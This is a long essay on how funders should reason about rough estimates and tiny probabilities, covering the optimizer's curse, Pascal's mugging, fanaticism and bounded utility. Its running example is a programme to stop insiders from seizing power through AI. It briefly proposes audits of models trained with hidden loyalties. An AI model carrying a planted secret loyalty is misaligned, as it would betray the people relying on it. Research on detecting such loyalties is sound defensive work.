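The curse weakens when options really differ. If the three programmes are truly worth −1, 0 and 1, the funder picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, with an average disappointment of 0.54. Smith and Winkler's original paper gave only 0.22, an error fixed in their *Correction* (2007). Shared errors also weaken the curse. If two programmes against the insiders both rely on the 1-in-1,000 estimate, an error in it doesn't affect which of them looks better, but it does affect how both compare with a health charity.

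The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a judgement, made beforehand, of how good such options tend to be. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate did this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer's real ones, each with the average score of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used that example in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He argued that donors should reduce rough estimates of a charity's value in the same way, and by much more than they usually do. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, then:

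adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m is the average of the prior and s its standard deviation, x is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error. The less certain of the two gets less weight. With a prior of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 becomes:

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

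In the last row, the error is as large as the estimate. Whenever that is true, this prior reduces an estimate of x to x/(x² + 1), so a larger claim ends up with a lower value. Karnofsky therefore thought it was a mistake to divide a suspicious estimate by a round number such as 100, because the right reduction depends on how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior.

### How much depends on the prior

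Counting future generations, the programme saves an estimated 10,000 lives per $1 million, compared with 200 for the health charities. Suppose the error in the programme's estimate has a standard deviation of 10,000, and the prior average for speculative projects is zero because many achieve nothing and some do harm. The adjusted estimate then depends on how much the funder thinks the value of such projects varies.

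| Standard deviation of the prior, in lives per $1 million | Adjusted value, in lives per $1 million | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | $250,000 |
| 1,000 | 99 | $10,000 |
| 2,000 | 385 | $2,600 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | $500 |

The first two priors favour the health charities, and the last two favour the programme. A comment by David Barry under Karnofsky's post shows the same problem with ordinary charities. Barry started from an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that this figure was among the best 5 per cent. The typical charity would then save a life for $260 if the middle 95 per cent of charities spanned a tenfold range in cost-effectiveness, and for $4,500 if they spanned a ten-thousandfold range.

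The first row of the table also has an odd consequence. If we count only living people, the programme saves 10 lives per $1 million. If the error in that estimate is also 10, the same prior leaves the estimate almost unchanged. Counting future people as well reduces the adjusted value from about 10 to 4, which makes no sense if the programme is expected to help them. This happens because the prior comes from experience of what projects do for living people, while the estimate also counts people who may live thousands of years from now. If future generations count, the prior has to include them too, and the value of other projects will then vary much more.

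In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, but said that a normal distribution is the wrong prior for some cases. Suppose 1 programme in 1,000 saves 10,000 lives per $1 million and the rest save none. That prior has an average of 10 lives per $1 million and a standard deviation of about 316. Evidence that is 50 times more likely if a programme works than if it doesn't raises the chance that this one works to about 5 per cent, and its expected value to about 480 lives per $1 million. A normal prior with the same average and standard deviation, combined with the rough estimate above, gives only about 20. Karnofsky replied that normal or similar curves were more reasonable than Ord thought, and that most of his argument did not depend on them.

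Ben-Haim raises the problem of where the prior should come from, and Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) criticizes the proposed remedy for replacing one hard problem with a harder one. A funder with results from many similar projects can use statistical methods to estimate how much they vary. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used a method of this type, as did a similar paper published a year later. But nobody has comparable results for programmes to prevent a world takeover.

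Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post and later co-founded Anthropic, said in the comments that the formula was meant to show why raw estimates mislead, and that using it for precise calculations was much harder. It seems right to use the formula the same way here, as a good reason for a funder to distrust the $100 figure but not as a reliable way to calculate a better one.

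### Which input to research first

The next table starts from the estimate for living people, $100,000 per life, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Pessimistic value | Cost per life | Optimistic value | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of takeover | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| Share of the risk removed | 1% | 0.01% | $10 million | 5% | $20,000 |
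| Stakes, living people only | 100 million lives | 10 million | $1 million | 1 billion | $10,000 |
| Stakes, future generations only | Not counted | 500 million | $20,000 | 50 trillion | $0.20 |
| Cost of the programme | $100 million | $200 million | $200,000 | $50 million | $50,000 |

("Pessimistic" and "optimistic" refer to the value of the programme, so a higher risk counts as optimistic.)

Estimates of the stakes for future generations vary the most, and research is unlikely to narrow the range much, because the stakes depend on moral judgements and on events centuries away. A donor should state openly what value they chose for these stakes and show the result with and without them. Better forecasts could improve the estimate of the probability of takeover, but that probability is the same for every programme against the insiders, so it doesn't help a donor choose among them.

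The share of the risk removed is the input most worth researching. It differs between programmes, and the true figure could be zero or, if side effects are included, negative. It is also easy to overestimate, because other people might do the same work anyway and later grants usually achieve less than the first. These diminishing returns matter for a programme this large, since the only public grant round on the problem that 80,000 Hours knew of in September 2025 was worth $4 million.

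Funders can also test part of the estimate. Before paying for a large auditing programme, for example, they could have one team train hidden loyalties into test models and see how many the auditors find. Suppose the 1 per cent figure is the average of two equally likely values, 2 per cent and zero, and a $1 million trial would show which is true. The funder would then spend the $100 million only if the figure were 2 per cent, when the expected benefit would be 2,000 lives. Averaged over both cases, the expected benefit stays at 1,000 lives, but the expected cost, including the trial, falls to $51 million, or $51,000 per life.

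## Testing whether the argument is a Pascal's mugging

If future generations count, the programme against the twenty insiders saves a life for $100. Nearly all of the programme's value then comes from multiplying a very small change in probability by a very large number of lives. Critics often dismiss such arguments as a Pascal's wager or a Pascal's mugging, after two cases in which this kind of multiplication seems to give an absurd answer. The label is sometimes fair, but people also apply it to ordinary risks, so an assessor needs to know what goes wrong in the original cases.

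The wager comes from notes that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal left unfinished at his death in 1662. Pascal did not try to prove there that God exists. He argued that believing is the better bet, since a believer gains an infinite reward if God exists and loses only something finite otherwise. Let p be the probability that God exists and f the finite value of a devout life if God does not exist:

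EV(believing) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f = ∞

The expected value of believing in God is infinite for any probability p above zero that God exists, while the expected value of not believing is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* treats the possibility of rival gods as the most important objection to the wager's table of rewards. Another god might reward other beliefs, and Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could use the same argument. Infinite rewards also make it impossible to rank the options. Tossing a coin to decide whether to believe gives a 50% chance of an infinite reward, so its expected value is still infinite. The same is true of ignoring the question, since a person who does so might be converted later.

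The difficulty remains even if the reward is finite. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, point out that Pascal only had to persuade a finite number of readers. If the most doubtful of them gives God one chance in a trillion of existing, a finite reward several trillion times as large as what they would give up by believing would be enough.

### How the mugging works

Yudkowsky (2007) described a finite version in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. One arrow means raising to a power, so 3↑3 is 27. Each further arrow repeats the previous operation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high. The number with four arrows is too large to compare to anything, though it takes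 only six characters to write.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue in which a robber who has forgotten his gun meets Pascal in an alley. The robber offers to repay ten times what is in Pascal's wallet the next day. Pascal gives him one chance in 1,000 of keeping his word, so the robber raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal still isn't tempted, because he finds so large a repayment much harder to believe. The robber then claims to have magic powers that can supply any number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the robber has these powers and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal and the robber promises 1,000 quadrillion, so Pascal hands it over for an expected 100 happy days.

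The trick depends on how fast the listener's disbelief grows. Suppose that each time the stranger multiplies the promise by 1,000, the listener finds it only ten times less likely:

| Happy days promised | Listener's probability | Expected happy days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | 1,000 |

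The product rises a hundredfold with each row and has no upper limit, so the stranger can always name a number large enough to make the offer worth accepting. If the listener's probability fell a thousandfold each time instead, the product would stay at 0.001. Pascal's disbelief grew fast enough to offset the larger promises while they were discussing money, since few robbers have 20,000 livres. It no longer did once they moved on to magic, because someone who could really conjure up happy days could presumably conjure up any number of them.

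Yudkowsky traced the problem to a standard formal rule for setting starting probabilities, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit (a one or a zero) that a computer program needs to specify it. A promise to save a googol lives (1 followed by a hundred zeros) causes no trouble, because it takes about 332 halvings to outweigh a googol, and a universe run by a magician could well need more than 332 bits to describe. But outweighing a googolplex (1 followed by a googol zeros) would take more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, even though the number itself is easy to specify. For this reason, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, thought Bostrom's robber had promised too little to cause real trouble. The robber promised a thousand quadrillion, which is only 10¹⁸, and Yudkowsky was willing to give a stranger's magic powers a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸.

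Almost nobody thinks Pascal should pay. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his understanding of rationality than pay. Some philosophers respond by changing the decision rule, for example by ignoring very small probabilities or capping how good an outcome can be. Others keep multiplying probabilities by values and look for a mistake in the numbers.

### Whether opposite possibilities cancel out

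You could answer that the mugger might kill those people if you do pay. If that is as likely as his killing them if you don't, the two possibilities cancel and you can keep your five dollars. The objection about rival gods uses the same reasoning. Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2007 post disagreed about whether it works. One thought the threat must be some evidence of what the mugger will do, because people keep their word more often than chance would suggest. Another replied that someone who makes an outrageous claim to get money has given you a reason to distrust him.

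Yudkowsky replied that with stakes this large, the two possibilities would have to cancel exactly. Suppose 10³⁰ lives are at stake, the chance that paying saves them is 1 in 10²⁰, and the chance that paying kills them is smaller by one part in a thousand. The difference is 1 in 10²³, so paying still saves 10 million lives in expectation. We have no reason to expect the two chances to be exactly equal.

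He is right that this doesn't solve the mugging. But when two enormous possibilities nearly cancel, the recommendation depends on a difference nobody can estimate, which is a good reason to distrust the calculation. Work to prevent a takeover is different because we can say how it would help. For example, auditors who find a secret loyalty in a military system make the insiders' plan less likely to succeed. Side effects, such as officials misusing new powers over AI companies, count against that benefit, but we have no reason to assume they cancel it.

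### The leverage penalty

Hanson suggested a better reply. In a world of X people, very few can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so a randomly chosen person probably isn't one of them. Yudkowsky put rough numbers on this by assuming that at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event, and that at most ten such events can settle any one person's fate. Together these give:

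P(your decision settles the fate of X people) ≤ 100 ÷ X

The leverage penalty limits the probability of affecting X lives to at most 100/X. The expected effect is then at most 100 lives, however large X is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. But saving 100 lives for five dollars would still be a bargain, so Yudkowsky combined the penalty with the earlier rule that assigns lower probabilities to more complicated hypotheses.

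The problem with starting from a probability of one in a googolplex is that no evidence you could see in a lifetime would raise it above a negligible level. Yudkowsky imagines the mugger tearing open the sky to reveal a vast image of himself at a keyboard. Even then, you would keep insisting that he cannot save those people. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons this way a Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. The Muggle would also have to reject a well-confirmed theory of physics if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

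Yudkowsky later noticed that the penalty works better in practice than this suggests. Suppose you see the sky open, and this is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if he is lying. Your probability that he is telling the truth rises from 1/X to a billion/X, so you pay, because paying now saves a billion lives in expectation. Your behaviour then depends on the strength of the evidence instead of the size of the promise. But Yudkowsky found it suspicious that you would pay someone you still believed was almost certainly lying. He said that if he ever saw the sky open, he would conclude that his starting probability had been wrong, and he called the problem wide open.

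The difficulty disappears with smaller numbers. For the 8 billion people alive today, the formula gives a starting probability of 1 in 80 million that you can settle everyone's fate. A director of the leading AI company can overcome most of that improbability from their job alone, since only a handful of people have it. Yudkowsky made the same point about a far larger future, with 10⁸⁰ centuries of life in it. The starting probability that people on Earth today would decide its fate is about 1 in 10⁶⁸, and he thought that just looking around the room gave enough evidence to overcome it.

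The penalty also reduces only the chance that you in particular could stop a takeover, not the chance that a takeover happens. Any given person is very unlikely to be one of twenty insiders with sole control of the best AI, just as any given person is very unlikely to be president even though there is always a president.

### Probabilities that come from ignorance

In *Beware Pascal's Scams* (2012), Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, warned against movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with huge consequences. He argued that outside a lottery, a low probability usually reflects evidence too poor to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion. A 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion seems to justify nearly $1 million of effort, but a little more information could change the estimated probability enormously.

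He added that the new evidence is as likely to lower the probability by some factor as to raise it by the same factor, or somewhat more likely to lower it. The first of these cannot be right. Suppose an estimate of 1 in 1,000 will soon become either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If both were equally likely, the average would be about 1 in 200, and that should have been the estimate all along. For the average to stay at 1 in 1,000, the chance of the rise must be 1 in 11:

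1/11 × 0.01 + 10/11 × 0.0001 = 0.001

So a shaky estimate will probably fall when better evidence arrives, as Szabo suspected. This doesn't make the present estimate too high, because the occasional large rise makes up for the many falls. Poor evidence does justify spending money on better evidence before spending it on the programme.

Szabo's warning is more serious if people chose their first estimate carelessly. Someone with no idea how likely an event is may write 1 in 1,000 because it sounds modest, when careful study would have given 1 in a billion. Errors of this kind consistently overstate the probability, and Karnofsky's adjustment for rough estimates is one way to correct them.

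### Large stakes are not enough

Yudkowsky had already complained about the opposite mistake in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). He had noticed that people called an argument a Pascal's wager as soon as somebody mentioned a large payoff. In his view, the wager fails because the probability is tiny and other equally unlikely possibilities offer the opposite payoff, not because the reward is large. In his example, a critic hears that cryonics might add a thousand years to someone's life and observes that such a payoff would justify the cost even at a tiny probability. The critic then concludes that the probability must be tiny and stops thinking about it, without having looked at any evidence about freezing and reviving people.

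A commenter in a later LessWrong thread, *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, disagreed, arguing that any wager with a finite payoff needs a fairly high probability to work, so the danger is overestimating that probability. The objection is fair, because someone who says "the risk is 10 per cent, so this is no Pascal's wager" has answered the charge only if the 10 per cent is well founded.

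The charge is still common. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow made it in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), after a panel with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Bengio had argued that the mere possibility of harm from superhuman AI made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow, who does not believe current methods will lead to intelligence, asked in reply, "how do you know when you've lost?" He wrote that people had already spent more than $1.4 trillion, and that believers could always ask for more, however much was spent without success.

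That money was spent on building AI, whereas Bengio was asking for precautions against it, so the example doesn't apply to him. The question is still a good one, and it is harder to answer for precautions, because a world in which they worked looks much like one in which nobody needed them. A funder can answer it by saying in advance what would lower the estimate. In the running case, the estimate might fall if, in ten years, people still crew nearly all weapons and auditors reliably find the loyalties that test teams hide in AI systems. If the funder can't name any such observation, Doctorow's complaint is justified.

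Doctorow also fears concentrated power, but he thinks it already exists. He writes that an American president could cripple Denmark by cutting off its access to American software. So someone can reject every prediction about superintelligence and still worry about a few people controlling technology that whole countries depend on.

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers the charge with estimates from people who work on AI safety. When the author asked them how likely human extinction was within a decade, they gave figures such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent. The author's own figure was around 1 per cent. Nobody said the chance was one in a sextillion (1 followed by 21 zeros) but still worth worrying about because so many people might live in the future.

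The critics' best answer, given in a comment under the post, is that the tiny probability is the chance that the future will contain septillions of people, and that a high risk of extinction makes such a future even less likely. This objection applies to the donor who counts future generations. The figure of a trillion later lives assumed that the new order lasts 10,000 years. The chance of that ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to 35 per cent, depending on how secure its rulers are, and even the lowest figure is too high for a Pascal's mugging. But a donor who counts septillions of people has to assume much more, such as the settlement of other stars, and most of the result then depends on assumptions that nobody can test.

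In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tries to get a free pint of beer out of a descendant of Pascal. The stranger relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act could affect it, with no appeal to magic. The size of the future alone is a poor reason to fund anything if a large enough future can also justify buying a stranger a drink.

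### One person's chance of making a difference

Even if an event is likely, a single person may have almost no chance of changing it. Readers of Szabo's essay argued about this in a LessWrong thread, *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*. One defended the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, by saying that it considered the dangers of AI quite probable. Others answered that donors should consider the institute's chance of averting the danger, which seemed minuscule. A donation would matter only if the institute succeeded where everyone else would have failed.

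Voting is the usual comparison. One of the parties will certainly win, but a single voter hardly ever decides which. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, another forum post, puts the chance of casting the deciding vote at about k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election is. With 10 million voters and k at 5, the chance is 1 in 2 million. Suppose the better party would make each of 20 million citizens $500 better off:

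20,000,000 × $500 ÷ 2,000,000 = $5,000

Voting is therefore well worth an hour's queuing if the voter cares about other people and is right about which party is better, and few people would call this reasoning a Pascal's mugging.

The same arithmetic applies to a small donor. The $100 million programme lowers the chance of a takeover by 1 in 100,000. If each dollar contributes equally, a gift of $1,000 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. With 100 million lives at stake, the gift saves an expected 0.01 lives, so the cost per life is $100,000, the same as for the whole programme. Somebody who ignores any reduction smaller than 1 in a million would fund the programme but reject each of the 100,000 gifts that could pay for it.

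The forum post estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Someone who did this once a day for fifty years would have about a 14 per cent chance of being seriously hurt. An assessor should therefore judge whether a probability is too small to count by looking at the whole effort or habit, not at one person's share of it.

The institute's critics had noticed a limit to the comparison with voting. Every valid vote adds to the total, but a gift to researchers who are looking in the wrong place may add nothing, and then no payoff is large enough to justify it. This is another reason to run a small trial before paying for the full programme.

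### Four questions to ask

These arguments suggest four questions for anyone who suspects a Pascal's mugging.

The first test is how small the probability is. The forum post on small probabilities suggests one in a million as a cautious threshold, above which nobody should call an argument a Pascal's mugging. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, yet pilots train for engine failure and passengers want them to. The risk of a planet-killing asteroid impact is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and astronomers still look for such asteroids.

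It also matters whether evidence can change the estimate. A commenter on the same post argued that even a one-in-a-trillion chance can be a sound basis for action if it comes from good data, as it might for an asteroid programme. But a made-up number could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and people who make one up often can't say what would change it.

An assessor should then ask whether the action is about as likely to cause the opposite outcome. If nobody can explain why it would help more than it harms, a larger payoff doesn't strengthen the case for it.

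Finally, an advocate may have chosen the payoff to win the argument. Bostrom's robber first asked Pascal for his probability, then named a reward large enough to outweigh it. A funder can guard against this by settling the size of the stakes before anyone estimates the probability, and by being suspicious of an advocate who claims a larger future whenever the probability estimate falls.

The $100 million could save 20,000 lives through health charities. The stakes at which the programme matches this, if it removes 1 per cent of the risk, are:

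stakes needed = 20,000 ÷ (probability of takeover × 0.01)

| | Takeover at 1 in 10 | Takeover at 1 in 1,000 | Takeover at 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How small is it? | An everyday risk | Small, but people insure against less | Far below the one-in-a-million line |
| Can evidence move it? | Yes, for example audits and the pace of military automation | Yes, the same evidence | Hardly, since nobody could tell it from 1 in a billion |
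| Is the opposite outcome as likely? | Probably not, but side effects need an estimate | The same | Nobody can tell |
| Stakes needed to match the charities | 20 million lives | 2 billion lives | 2 quintillion lives |

At a probability of 1 in 10, the argument is not a Pascal's mugging. The estimated stakes for living people are 100 million lives, five times the number needed for the donor to prefer the programme to the charities, even ignoring future generations.

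At 1 in 1,000 the probability is still ordinary, but the donor needs stakes of 2 billion lives, which for most people means counting future generations. Whether the argument is a mugging then depends on how the donor estimated the stakes. If the estimate follows from stated assumptions about how long the rulers would last, a critic can dispute those assumptions. If the donor first tried a century, found it wasn't enough and then wrote down a million years, the critic is right to object. An American agency doesn't face this problem, because the programme passed its test counting only living Americans.

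If the risk is 1 in a trillion, the argument is a Pascal's mugging, even if the advocate is sincere. Removing the whole risk would save an expected ten-thousandth of a life among people alive today. The programme would beat the charities only if 2 quintillion lives were at stake, about 20 million times as many people as have ever lived. Any unforeseen effect of the programme, good or bad, would probably matter more than the intended one.

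Few assessors who allow for mistakes in their own reasoning will end up at 1 in a trillion, because even a small chance that the argument is wrong is usually larger than that. In Bostrom's dialogue, the robber also uses fallibility to get Pascal to admit a small chance of magic. Yudkowsky's answer was that fallibility cannot raise the probability of every claim, because the total would then exceed 1. If a million strangers each tell a different story and at most one can be true, their average probability cannot be more than one in a million. A claim needs some support before an assessor gives it more than an equal share of the probability. A takeover by insiders has some, including a long record of coups and companies that already keep powerful models to themselves, while the robber has only his word.

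## Choosing a rule for very small probabilities

Even if the evidence for a tiny probability is sound and the stakes aren't exaggerated, a decision-maker still has to decide how much that probability should count. One rule is to multiply it by the stakes, but this can require Pascal to hand his wallet to a mugger who promises a large enough reward. The alternatives have consequences that are about as hard to accept.

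Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain why with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9 per cent of the time, then for one that gives 100 years and works 99.8 per cent of the time, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only a thousandth, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give a number of years with 50,000 zeros, but the chance that it works is below 1 in 10²¹, and its owner dies that night.

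Beckstead and Thomas call a rule reckless if it recommends every swap, and timid if it rejects some swap however much larger the new prize is. The only other option is a rule that recommends each swap but doesn't rank the last ticket above the first. Such a rule violates transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Few philosophers want to give up transitivity, partly because of the money pump argument. Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This person trades A for C, then C for B, then pays a small sum to get A back, ending up with A again but less money. Most of the debate is therefore about whether to be reckless or timid.

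### Unlimited expected value

Expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) accepts this and defends fanaticism, the view that for any good you could have for certain, and any probability above zero, some larger good at that probability is better. In the paper's main example, $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or pay for research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. If the research succeeds, infinitely many happy lives might follow in the far future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and would still favour it if the same $2,000 could save a billion people today.

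Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson distrusts this reaction because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that wrongly matches one person in 100 as on evidence that wrongly matches one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

Wilkinson's strongest argument relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Almost everyone agrees that you should prefer the dominant option. A tiny chance of a vast prize doesn't normally dominate a sure good, because the sure good is more likely to reach modest levels. But the total value of the world also depends on things we can't affect and know little about, such as whether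 distant planets have inhabitants, and this changes the comparison.

Take the $100 million from the running case. Suppose that health charities would save 20,000 lives for certain, and that the programme against the insiders has a 1 in 100,000 chance of securing the equivalent of 100 billion lives. Suppose also that our uncertainty about the rest of the universe follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but makes extreme values much more likely. Half of the probability lies within 10 billion lives of the middle. Now pick the level of total value in the middle of the curve and ask how often each option makes the difference between missing it and reaching it:

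charities: chance that the rest of the universe falls short by less than 20,000 lives ≈ 1 in 1.6 million

programme: 1/100,000 × chance that it falls short by less than 100 billion lives ≈ 1/100,000 × 0.47 ≈ 1 in 210,000

The programme is about seven times as likely as the charities to make the difference at this level, and at least six times as likely at every other level. It therefore dominates the charities, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

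Wilkinson uses this result against people who reject fanaticism:

1. If fanaticism is false, there is some sure good and some tiny probability such that no prize at that probability is better than the sure good.
2. Now add great uncertainty about something the choice can't affect, such as how well people lived in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago. With enough uncertainty of the right kind, a gamble on a large enough prize dominates the sure good, so even an opponent of fanaticism has to prefer the gamble.
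3. Suppose archaeologists then discover exactly how well those people lived. This adds the same fixed amount to both options, so it shouldn't affect which is better. The opponent goes back to saying that the gamble is no better than the sure good.
4. The opponent knows all this before anyone starts digging. They have to prefer the gamble today, although they know that any possible discovery would make them withdraw that preference.

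Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. The opponent could reject the third step, but then the right choice of charity today could depend on how well people lived in the Bronze Age.

Wilkinson's paper has drawn replies, among them Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024). The reply in Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, is that the fourth step also counts against fanatics. Imagine a game in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip saves two lives, on the second four, on the third eight, and so on. The expected number of lives is infinite:

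½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Now suppose there are two such games with separate coins, and the second is clearly better because it always saves one extra life. Any result of the second game is a finite number, such as 1,025 lives, and a fanatic would rather play the first game than save that many for certain. So fanatics also have a preference they know they will drop: they prefer the second game today, but will prefer the first once they learn the second's result, whatever it is. The principles behind Wilkinson's argument contradict fanaticism, so together they can't support it.

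Beckstead and Thomas similarly argue that timid rules let events in distant galaxies affect what we should do here. Russell shows that it is also hard for anyone else to ignore those galaxies. Let W be the original coin game, and let X and Y be games with the same chances but one life fewer in every result. W is better than either. If we can always ignore what happens far away, playing W here and W in another galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there. But suppose an extra coin links X and Y. On heads, X saves one life and Y saves twice W's result minus one, and on tails they swap. X and Y each still have the right chances, but together they always save twice W's result, the same as the pair of W games. The two pairs are therefore equally good in every case, which contradicts the claim that one is better.

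Russell doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false, and thinks it is too early to be confident in any of the views. The same principles support fanaticism again if we apply them only to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. Nobody has a convincing reason why the principles should hold for those gambles and fail for others, though the restriction may seem good enough in practice because a funder's estimates normally have finitely many outcomes.

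The worst consequence of unlimited expected value is what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. Someone who prefers a tiny chance of a vast finite good to any sure good must also prefer a tiny chance of an infinite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization that is nearly sure infinite value is impossible. If it followed this rule, it would probably spend almost everything on looking for infinite value instead of building a utopia. A funder who followed the rule would have to move the $100 million to any project with a slightly better chance of infinite value than the programme against the insiders.

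### Ignoring small probabilities

Probability discounting treats any probability below some threshold as zero. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends it by arguing that people can't calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so a usable rule has to tolerate small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. Smith lets the threshold vary between decisions, but a fixed one, such as 1 in a million, is simpler. Another philosopher, Bradley Monton, points out that we only live once. Maximizing expected value works well over a very long series of bets, but nobody lives long enough to collect on bets that pay once in a trillion times.

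Wilkinson replies to Smith that the threshold would need some tolerance too. If we may ignore probabilities below 1 in a million, and small errors are tolerable, then we should also be able to ignore those below 2 in a million, then 3 in a million, and eventually every probability. Wilkinson replies to Monton that the world's future depends on the decisions of countless people, and over that many decisions some long shots succeed. This second reply is fairly strong for a charity or government, but weaker for a bet so improbable that no one would ever win it even if all of humanity tried.

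A more basic difficulty is that the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. In the running case, a takeover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening over fifteen years, or about 1 in 5.5 million on any particular day. Someone who lists "takeover on 3 March", "takeover on 4 March" and so on as separate outcomes would therefore ignore every one of them, even though the total risk is the same.

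Beckstead and Thomas describe a repair they call tail discounting. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and, except to break ties, ignores those at either end that are so extreme that the chance of anything at least as extreme is below the threshold. Splitting the takeover into days then makes no difference, because the chance of something at least as bad as a takeover stays at 1 in 1,000 or more. But the rule treats chances just above and just below the threshold very differently. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it. And a long shot just above the threshold can still outweigh any sure good, although it is hardly more sensible than one just below.

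Discounters may also be open to sure losses, a problem that the philosopher Petra Kosonen has studied. Suppose a woman with a threshold of 1 in a million owns a lottery ticket with two draws. The ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of surviving the first draw and, if it does, a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning $1 billion in the second. Its chance of winning is therefore 1 in 10 million, so she considers it worthless. She pays $5 to exchange it for a promise of $1,000 if the ticket survives the first draw, because she values that promise at $10. If the ticket survives, its chance of winning rises above her threshold and she values it at $10,000, so she gives up the promise and another $5 to get the ticket back. She then has the same ticket as before and $10 less. If the ticket doesn't survive, she has lost $5. Either way, she is worse off than if she had refused to trade.

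She could refuse the first trade if she saw the second one coming, but philosophers have designed money pumps that also work on people with foresight. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) also cites an argument by Cibinel that discounting small probabilities avoids fanaticism only by making preferences run in a circle, the pattern that Gustafsson's money pump exploits.

Discounting may also achieve less than its supporters hope. *Summary*, a forum post about another of Kosonen's papers, describes her argument that people who ignore small probabilities still have reason to care about the far future. The running case is consistent with this, since the chance of a takeover is a thousand times the threshold and so would not be ignored.

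### A ceiling on value

Bounded utility keeps every probability but limits how much any outcome can be worth. A simple formula for such a limit is:

value of saving n lives = K × n ÷ (K + n)

K is the ceiling. With K set at 10 billion, the first lives count almost in full and later ones count less and less.

| Lives saved | Value, in lives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 999,900 |
| 10 billion | 5 billion |
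| 100 billion | 9.1 billion |
| 1 trillion | 9.9 billion |
| The mugger's 3↑↑↑↑3 | Just under 10 billion |

The mugger can no longer win just by naming a bigger number. If there is one chance in 10¹⁸ that he is telling the truth, paying him is worth at most 10¹⁰ ÷ 10¹⁸, or a hundred-millionth of a life. The same five dollars would save about a thousandth of a life through a health charity. But this only works if the listener thinks the promise is unlikely enough. At one chance in a trillion, paying for a large enough promise would be worth a hundredth of a life, which is more than the charity would save, so the listener would pay.

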